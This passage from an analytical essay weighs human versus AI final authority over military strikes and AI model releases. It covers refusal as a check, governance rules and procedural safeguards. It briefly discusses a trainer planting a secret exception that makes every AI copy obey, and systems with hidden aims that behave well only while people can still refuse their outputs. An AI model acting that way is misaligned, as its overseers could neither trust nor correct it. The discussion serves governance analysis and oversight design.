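2. Some of them may refuse, and the fear of refusal deters some attempts.
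3. AI systems that obey every order could replace these people.
4. People should therefore keep enough of these jobs for refusal to remain a real threat.

In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat a coup in the Soviet Union. Suppose an order needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 98%, but it falls to about 10% if software replaces all but five of them. In practice, people's choices are not independent and one refusal seldom stops a coup, but an early refusal can encourage others.

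Developers might make step 4 unnecessary by training systems to refuse illegal orders. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and AI systems would not fear for their families as soldiers might. But whoever trained the systems could add a secret exception that made every copy obey, whereas soldiers are less likely to share a single weakness.

The people who carry out orders provide protection because they can refuse, but this is not really an argument for a human final decision. A president who commands obedient machines makes every final decision, and nobody else can refuse. A government could therefore meet every requirement for human approval at the top and still lose that protection.

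### The cost of people's mistakes

The performance argument against a human arbiter is that people make mistakes that software would avoid.

1. A government should use the way of deciding that wrongly kills the fewest people.
2. For some tasks, software alone makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than people do, even when the software advises them.
3. Requiring a person to decide in those tasks therefore costs lives.

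Sparrow, a well-known critic of autonomous weapons, argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in at least some settings. Green collects evidence of people's mistakes outside the military. London police judged matches from a facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more of them stayed in jail. However, one evaluation found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

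People may also protect themselves at others' expense. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides a system can expect to be blamed personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. This gives an officer a reason to approve a recommended strike even when she doubts it.

In the earlier model, the tool alone judged 90% of buildings correctly, and the commander using it judged 85% correctly. Over 1,000 buildings, keeping her in charge would add 50 mistakes. But if her 150 mistakes killed one person each on average and the tool's 100 killed two, delegating would lead to 50 more deaths. The tool's mistakes could be worse if it repeated one across a whole city before anyone noticed. Wood adds that a system may hit enemy vehicles reliably without taking nearby civilians into account. Step 2 therefore needs evidence about deaths in the task itself, not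 just accuracy figures.

Ringquist and Thompson's concern about moral deskilling, described earlier, is an objection to evaluating each decision separately. Commanders who stop making decisions may judge badly when the system later fails. But a supporter of the performance argument can count the deaths caused by that bad judgment, so the objection may change the result without refuting step 1.

### Approval without influence

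A person who approves everything may protect nobody and still take the blame.

1. People who formally approve a system's outputs often lack the time, information or authority to correct them.
2. When the system fails, the public and officials tend to blame these people.
3. Requiring their approval therefore makes the system look safe and shields those who built or bought it.
4. Institutions should not rely on human approval unless the person can really change the result.

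Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and an indirect one wrongly indicated that there was plenty. Newspapers blamed human error. The case also supports the performance argument, since a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Either better displays or a rule against shutting off the pumps might have prevented the operators' mistake.

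In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so some of the blame could be fair, but she hadn't chosen to turn off the emergency braking.

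Elish offers a counterexample to step 2. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians could learn that the machine had failed only from patients who felt pain. They escaped blame partly because they clearly could not have intervened. Giving someone a button that she can't use well may therefore expose her to blame. An officer might also follow bad advice in the hope of blaming the system, but the public might blame her instead.

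Green's survey of 41 policy documents on government algorithms supports steps 1 and 3. He concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software. He also criticises a Wisconsin court that let judges use COMPAS, the crime-prediction program discussed earlier, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS. Green replies that a tool that never changes a sentence is useless, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

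Anyone who receives opaque advice has a similar problem. The commander gains little from the tool if she follows it only when she already agrees, but otherwise she relies on something she can't inspect. As with explanations, the solution is advice that points to something she can check for herself.

Neither Elish nor Green concludes that machines should decide alone. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to leave the algorithm out of the decision if they can't.

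### Rivals that delegate

The competition argument would apply even if everyone preferred human decisions.

1. A weapon that doesn't wait for a person acts faster and keeps working when the enemy jams its communications.
2. In some kinds of combat, this advantage decides who wins.
3. Once one state has such weapons, its rivals have a strong incentive to copy them.
4. A state that insists on human approval will therefore lose to one that does not.

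Sparrow expected states to come under this pressure, but he still thought it would be unethical to use such weapons. War on the Rocks disputes step 4, arguing that restraint is a source of strength because it holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. That is plausible for a long war that depends on allies, but it is little help to a ship's crew with four seconds to deal with each incoming missile.

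In a simple model, two states can both end up worse off by delegating the final decision to AI. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a crisis. A state that delegates while its rival doesn't raises its own chance to 60%, but each state that delegates adds a 2% chance of accidental war. Whatever the rival does, delegating improves a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and adds 2 points of risk, which is worthwhile if an accidental war would be less than five times as bad as losing the crisis. But if both states delegate, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of accidental war is about 4%.

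Both states would gain from an agreement not to delegate the final decision. Compliance would be hard to check, because the same weapon can often work with or without human approval. If accidental war would be more than five times as bad as losing, neither state should delegate, even if the other one does. In that case, step 4 may be true and still not justify delegation.

The argument that a human final decision takes too long is strongest when a delay of seconds matters. It is weaker for AI releases, because a company whose board takes a week to approve a release loses at most a week to a rival that lets software approve its own.

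### When the arbiter is the danger

People who want a human arbiter usually imagine a conscientious one.

1. Whoever makes the final decision can use the system for personal ends.
2. Some leaders are reckless or corrupt, and people who badly want power may be especially dangerous once they have it.
3. A system that could refuse would sometimes prevent a disaster that a human arbiter would cause.
4. Giving a person the last word is therefore not always safer.

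A president who expects to lose an election might order a strike to create an emergency. A chief executive might release a dangerous model shortly before selling shares.

The difficulty is in step 3, because someone has to decide what the system refuses. Power would then move from the president to whoever writes the system's instructions. A defender can reply that these people could publish the rules before anyone knew which leader they would restrain. This reply works only if nobody can secretly change the rules later. Even then, it supports letting the system block the president's orders but not issue its own.

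### Two recommendations without reasons

Suppose that, over thousands of past cases, an opaque AI adviser detected 99% of real dangers and gave a false alarm in 1% of the cases without danger.

One tense morning, it recommends that a president destroy a rival's nuclear missiles before the rival can fire them. It cannot say why. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, the recommendation multiplies the odds by 99 and raises the chance to only about 1%. Suppose a first strike would save S = 20 million lives if the attack is coming and cost K = 60 million if it isn't. Striking saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack, p, satisfies

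p > K / (K + S) = 60 / 80 = 75%

So the president should not strike.

In the second case, the same adviser recommends halting an AI company's training run, again without giving reasons. Suppose the chance that the run would cause a disaster that day was also 1 in 10,000, so the recommendation raises it to about 1%. A three-day pause to investigate would cost $6 million, and the disaster would cost $10 billion. If three days are enough to find the problem, the company should pause whenever the chance is above about 0.06% (6 / 10,006), so it should halt this run.

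The adviser, its record and the 1% chance are the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the company can resume its run and the president cannot recall a strike. Waiting also has irreversible consequences if the attack is real, but the president can still retaliate afterwards, and in the meantime she can check the radars and call the rival's leader.

In decisions about both war and AI, the evidence needed depends on how easily the action can be reversed. If the adviser recommended deleting the only copy of a model that hospitals relied on, the company should demand much better evidence. If it recommended that the president cancel a military exercise for a day, she could probably agree without knowing why. The cost of acting on a mistaken recommendation also matters. If a three-day pause would lose the company $100 million, its threshold for pausing would rise to about 1%, and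 the decision would be close.

A supporter of the performance argument might say that the president should strike if other evidence had already put the chance of an attack at 3%, because the recommendation would then raise it to 75%. But no adviser has a record of correct first strikes. If there is a 10% chance that the adviser does no better than a coin toss in a case this unusual, the president would need to start from about 16% to reach the same 75%.

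She also can't tell whether the adviser expects an attack or gives too little weight to the lives of the rival's citizens. And if Sparrow is right that victims' relatives deserve to know the reasons for a killing, a president who ordered a strike on this advice could give them only the adviser's record. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would reject this last objection, but should still hesitate because the adviser has no relevant record.

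### Ways to divide authority

Governments and companies can split authority between people and a system, for instance by having people set the rules in advance. Wood and Rebera's commander might let a system launch interceptors at missiles when certain conditions hold. The people who wrote the rule can answer for it, and nobody has to decide in seconds. But a rule covers only the cases its writers imagined. A rule that depends on the system's own judgement, such as one that releases any AI model whose risk the system forecasts to be low enough, also gives the system more authority than it appears to.

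A system might also have the power to **halt an action but not start one**. Suppose a commander and a system each approve 90% of justified strikes and 10% of unjustified ones, and their errors are independent. If a strike needs both approvals, 81% of justified strikes and 1% of unjustified ones go ahead. This rule works well when a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed one. It would be a bad rule for missile defence, because blocking 19% of justified interceptor launches would let missiles through. An enemy who hacked the system could also block a country's defences. If the commander can overrule a halt immediately, the system only gives warnings. A compromise is to let a second official overrule the halt after a fixed delay.

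Requiring **two people to agree** protects against one person's malice or breakdown. Two officers must act together to launch US land-based nuclear missiles, but the president alone can order their use, so the rule does little to restrain a reckless president. The second person also needs to be independent of the first. An outside evaluator whom the chief executive can't dismiss is a stronger check on the release of an AI model than the chief executive's deputy.

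**People could give AI systems more authority as evidence of their reliability accumulates.** War on the Rocks suggests that limits on AI in targeting could change as the technology improves, though not uniformly. Extending authority this way works best for frequent tasks with quick feedback. By the rule of thumb from the release example, showing that serious errors happen in fewer than 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000 comparable cases without a serious error. Realistic trials might provide that many cases for a missile-defence system, but there will never be that many for a system that advises on first strikes.

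The concern about hidden aims is harder to answer here, because a system builds up its record while people can still refuse its outputs, and it might behave differently once they can't. A government should therefore start with actions it can reverse, keep checking a random sample of the system's outputs, and decide beforehand what would make it take the authority back. It should also keep enough trained people to do so.

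These arrangements suit different decisions. A company could let software halt a training run and leave the decision to resume to people. Software could briefly delay a release, but a person independent of the company should have to agree before the release goes ahead. Missile defence needs rules set in advance. For strikes where people may die and there is time to think, the commander should decide, but software should be able to make her wait. At least two people should have to agree to a nuclear first strike, and no recommendation from an opaque system should count as sufficient evidence for one.

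### Evidence that should change minds

| Someone who believes that... | Should reconsider if... |
|---|---|
| Only a human decision makes anyone answerable | Courts regularly hold the people who built or deployed a delegated system to account, and victims' families learn why it acted |
| People notice what systems miss | Systems find more of the oddities that testers have planted in realistic cases than experienced officers do |
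| Systems may have hidden aims | Auditors reliably find aims that other researchers have secretly trained into models, and models behave the same when they believe nobody can stop them |
| Human refusal limits abuse of power | Independent teams repeatedly fail to make systems obey illegal orders, even with access to the training process |
| Software alone would save lives | In trials of the same task, people using the software cause less serious harm than the software alone |
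| Human approval only supplies someone to blame | Reviewers catch most planted errors at normal working speed, and superiors support those who refuse |
| Rivals that delegate will win | Forces that require human approval do equally well in exercises with jamming and time pressure, or rivals accept limits that inspectors can check |
| The arbiter is the greatest danger | Independent officials repeatedly block unlawful orders, and leaders cannot dismiss them for it |

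Evidence that an AI system has a better record than people will not persuade someone who thinks a government must never kill without a reason that a person can state. That view is reasonable, but following it may lead to more deaths, and its defenders should say how many they would accept. Supporters of delegating the decision to AI should likewise say how much risk of a rare disaster they would accept in return for fewer everyday mistakes.

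## Rules that require human judgement

Governments and AI companies have promised in many documents that a person will make the most serious decisions. Readers can judge such a promise by asking who must decide, what information and time that person must have, and how anyone else could check. Most current rules specify who must decide, but few set a standard for that person's information or time, and outsiders can seldom check either.

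### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people's judgement, not only their formal approval, determines the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, but governments have never agreed on exactly what it requires. Under most proposals, users must be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do, know enough about the target and the people near it, have time to step in, and answer for the result. The commander in the earlier example would have little control in this sense if she had 20 seconds to decide on a target she knew only as a mark on a map.

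The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argue that the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement without controlling each shot. For example, a captain exercises judgement by deciding when the ship's automatic defences may fire, even if nobody approves each interception. This flexibility makes sense when a crew has four seconds to respond to each missile. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a critic can't show that 20 seconds was too little unless the armed force has said how much would be enough. The word "meaningful" has the same weakness until someone turns it into a procedure.

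### What the law of armed conflict asks

An attacker has the same legal duties with or without AI advice. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

**Distinction** means that the commander may attack the warehouse only if it is a military objective. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires her to presume that a place civilians normally use, such as a home or a school, is civilian if there is doubt. The treaty contains no percentage, so the tool's 87% does not determine whether she may attack. She also has to consider what the number leaves out, such as the age of the data.

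**Proportionality** means weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A tool can estimate that a strike on rockets will kill one civilian, but the commander has to judge whether destroying the rockets justifies that death.

**Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target. Article 57 of the protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the Lieber Institute article, this is one of the few places where the law implies a human decision-maker. The duty therefore applies to both the staff who prepare a target and the commander who approves it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

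"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. If the commander has an hour and an observer near the warehouse, relying on the tool alone may breach the duty. Better software can also raise the standard, because once a tool can compare a target with public maps in seconds, an armed force will find it harder to argue that the check was impracticable.

Enforcement of these rules is weak. Investigators judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an officer who relied on a wrong recommendation may have broken no rule. War crimes also generally require a guilty state of mind, which someone who makes an honest mistake does not have. Armed forces seldom publish the records that would show what the officer saw and how long she looked at it.

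The Lieber Institute article warns that a high threat score can lead officers to treat someone as a fighter, even if the tool never classifies anyone legally. The score measures only probability, while the law requires a judgement. According to the article, minimum review times may reduce this risk but are unlikely to be sufficient, because developers build assumptions into the tool long before an officer sees the score.

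### Directive 3000.09 and the missing rule on advice

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as many homing missiles do. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use. Exceptions include some automatic defences for ships and bases.

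The directive specifies who must approve a weapon and requires realistic testing and training. It sets no minimum time for the person who uses the weapon. The reviews take place inside the Pentagon.

The directive also covers only weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action because policymakers presume that such software preserves human judgement. If a homing missile destroys a warehouse because a tool wrongly marked it as a rocket store, the directive covers the missile, which worked as intended, but not the tool.

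Other rules still apply to the officer who uses the tool, including the law of armed conflict and the military's targeting procedures. What the directive lacks is a duty to review the software itself before commanders depend on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend it in four ways:

- For each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, a named person in the chain of command would be accountable.
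- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.
- Developers would preserve logs and readable records of the system's reasoning.
- Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they review weapons.

A rule requiring a named person is the easiest of these to check, but it may only provide someone to blame. Careful review would protect civilians better but take far longer. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of five stages would take 833 hours, the work of about 104 people for one eight-hour shift. Lawyers would have to repeat their review whenever an update changed how the tool behaved. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined a recommendation.

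### What changed in US policy in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue the new version and requires annual reviews afterwards. The new version is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum does not mention decision support. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report. No later news report appears to announce a new version, so the gap seems to remain, although the Pentagon could have issued the revision without publicity.

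*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a memorandum in which the sentence that makes commanders accountable refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not to the choice of targets. The Council on Foreign Relations, which published the assessment, describes the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command.

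Other Pentagon documents favour speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in today's systems and envisions a future in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would be a change from decision support to delegation. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes current practice, so it can be consistent with the future the doctrine envisions.

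In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and surveyed one official from each. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

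Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The audit shows that outsiders can check compliance when they have legal access. But the tenets come from a memo and are not binding, so the auditors could only recommend clearer responsibilities and more staff.

Congress has not clearly set how long an officer must spend on an AI model's advice either. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, which could cover decision support, but testing a model does not set a minimum review time. For 2027, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). An officer who approves a recommendation in 20 seconds still has that authority,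 so a provision limited to authority would change little for decision support.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not ensure control. The 2027 defense bill still seemed unsettled in early December, with a dispute over a new command for autonomous warfare among the remaining issues, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Senate's version would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If the final act made one command responsible for both fielding and testing autonomous systems, Congress would have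 reason to ask for an independent tester.

### International declarations and the Geneva talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers AI advice because it counts decision-support systems as military AI. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree, among other things, to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, to use methods that their own experts can audit, and to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. But the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

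The UN General Assembly affirmed in a December 2024 resolution that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution covers targeting software as well as weapons, but it adds no new duty for an officer who receives advice from AI.

The talks in Geneva are narrower and concern lethal autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a draft text still required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before an attack. This was the closest the draft came to a rule on AI advice. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting, says that US and Russian delegates had this requirement removed during about 15 hours of closed talks on the last day. They also had the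 words "predictably" and "reliably" removed, along with a duty to consider ethics. The account relies on three unnamed people, and the US and Russian governments did not comment.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate".

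The choice of word matters because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters could therefore write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision support unless it restored something like the deleted check on targets.

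### Nuclear commitments

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders. It covers the decision but not the warnings and recommendations that lead to it. If an opaque system reported "attack under way, 99%" and a president had five minutes to respond, the president would still control the decision in this sense. The statement is a political commitment with no provision for inspection, and neither government would readily show the other its command systems.

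The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice. In October 2024, guidance accompanying Biden's national security memorandum on AI banned AI uses that would remove that human.

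Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which apparently includes the ban. The new memorandum's classified annex or other orders may contain a replacement. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy does not cover the advice a president receives before deciding.

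Wider commitments have made little progress. The first version of the 2023 Political Declaration included human control over nuclear use, but the version that states endorsed that November did not. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. Axios reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue on AI. They could use the dialogue to define what a leader must know, and from which independent sources, for human control to be meaningful in a nuclear crisis.

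### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to require human judgement through a contract. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Defence contractors then had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their military work.

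Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covers advice, so an officer could respect both and still have Claude rank targets, as staff reportedly did in the war with Iran. The dispute is about who sets the limit on delegation. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, so under "all lawful uses" the requirement of human judgement would depend largely on the Pentagon's own policy. Anthropic's terms would make it depend on an unelected company instead.

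The government used two laws, which led to separate cases. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that one law focuses on adversarial or malicious conduct, while the other covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology.

Anthropic won the case under the narrower law. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and could give no reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

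Anthropic lost under the broader law on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

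The Pentagon is right that a commander needs to know whether a tool will work during a lawful mission. That is a reason to buy a different tool, but it doesn't by itself justify barring contractors from using Anthropic's models in their military work. Openly stated limits are easier to plan around than hidden ones. Seventeen former national security officials, supporting Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could discourage other developers from setting safeguards. This is plausible, though a company could still restrict its models and give up military sales.

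Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, though *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. No later decision appears to be public.

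A victory for Anthropic might not restore its limits. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The government could therefore drop the label and still refuse to buy a model with such limits.

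### Who may release an AI model

No general US law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. The company decides, under a framework it wrote. The table describes the published arrangements, some of which may have changed. For example, Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

| Company and framework | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who can check or stop the decision |
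|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff who assess the model's risks | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members a separate trust can appoint |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | A company governance body, such as a safety council | Google's management |

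These frameworks are clearer than most military rules about who decides. They give less detail about what those people must read. A committee with the power to stop a release may receive only a summary by staff who want the release to go ahead, and the frameworks set no minimum time for reading it. Companies can also loosen their commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported.

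None of the three frameworks appears to regulate the advice AI gives to decision-makers. OpenAI's comes closest, since it pairs automated tests with deeper examinations by experts. A framework could require every release file to state which tests AI graded, how many of those grades a person had checked, and which passages AI wrote. This would show directors which parts of the file to check, at almost no cost to the company.

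Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to that of staff, but this access would not let them veto the company's decisions. They could warn the board, publish their disagreement if their terms allow it, or leave. Publication may be a strong sanction when investors and regulators are watching, but it comes too late if the company has already released the model's weights, the numbers that others need to run their own copies.

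The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 could strengthen these checks. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could help most at companies whose boards have no such committee. But an auditor of internal controls mainly checks whether a company followed its own procedure. A company could therefore pass the audit even if its procedure let the chief executive release a model after reading a one-page AI summary. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

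State law gives some of the companies' promises more force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that skipped its own review could therefore be fined. However, the law leaves the content of the review largely to the company, and the fine may not deter a developer expecting billions in revenue.

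### Procedural safeguards compared

A rule that requires human judgement needs procedures that leave evidence of that judgement. The five below would work for both military strikes and AI releases, but people can satisfy most of them without thinking.

| Safeguard | Evidence it produces | How people could satisfy it without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Time stamps | Wait until the time is up |
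| Recorded reasons | A written argument for each decision | Paste a standard text or let AI write it |
| Rejection-rate audit | The share of recommendations that each person refuses | Refuse a few at random |
| Operator training | Attendance or test scores | Pass the course and ignore it under pressure |
| After-action review | Findings about what went right and wrong | Review only the cases that caused a scandal |

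A **minimum review time** protects staff from superiors who want faster approvals. With a ten-minute minimum, an officer can approve at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. If all 48 reviews lasted exactly ten minutes, she probably spent some of that time waiting rather than reviewing. The rule also needs an exception for incoming missiles, and a force under pressure may apply it too broadly. For an AI company's board, a one-week minimum would do little harm, because few releases are so urgent that a week matters.

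Recorded reasons work best if people write them before they see the recommendation. A commander would note what she thinks a warehouse contains and why, then look at the AI tool's answer and record whether she changed her mind. An auditor could then see how often the tool changed her judgement and whether she had any evidence of her own. At three minutes each, recording reasons for 1,000 targets would take 50 hours. A board decides on only a few AI releases a year, so it has little excuse for not recording its reasons.

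A **rejection-rate audit** can mislead because two officers can refuse equally often but catch different numbers of errors. Suppose a tool recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. One officer refuses five, all of them wrong, and approves the other five wrong targets. Another refuses five at random and approves 9.5 wrong targets on average. An auditor could tell them apart by planting errors among the recommendations. Changes in one officer's rate are also informative. If she refuses 8% of recommendations in the morning and 1% at night, although the targets are similar, she may be too tired to continue. The method is nearly useless for a board, which makes too few decisions to have a meaningful rate.

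Training is easy to order but hard to evaluate. The Political Declaration and the June memorandum both call for it, but attendance doesn't show whether the training worked. An armed force would learn more from the delayed tests described earlier.

An **after-action review** is the only one of these safeguards that compares decisions with their outcomes. Investigators should choose which strikes to review at random, including those that seemed to succeed. If ten of 500 strikes hit the wrong target, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Investigators also need evidence from the ground, because the same sensors that misidentified a building may also misidentify the people killed there. For an AI release, the review could compare the forecast the board received with the misuse that occurred the following year.

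No published trial appears to have compared these safeguards, so choosing the best combination is a matter of judgement. When officers have time to consider a strike, recorded reasons and planted errors seem the most useful safeguards, with a minimum review time to make both practical. For releases, the board should record its reasons, read a random sample of the evidence and publish a review a year later. In both cases, someone outside the chain of command or the company's management should be able to read the records. For an armed force, an inspector with a security clearance could do this and report to the legislature how often officers missed planted errors, without revealing any targets.
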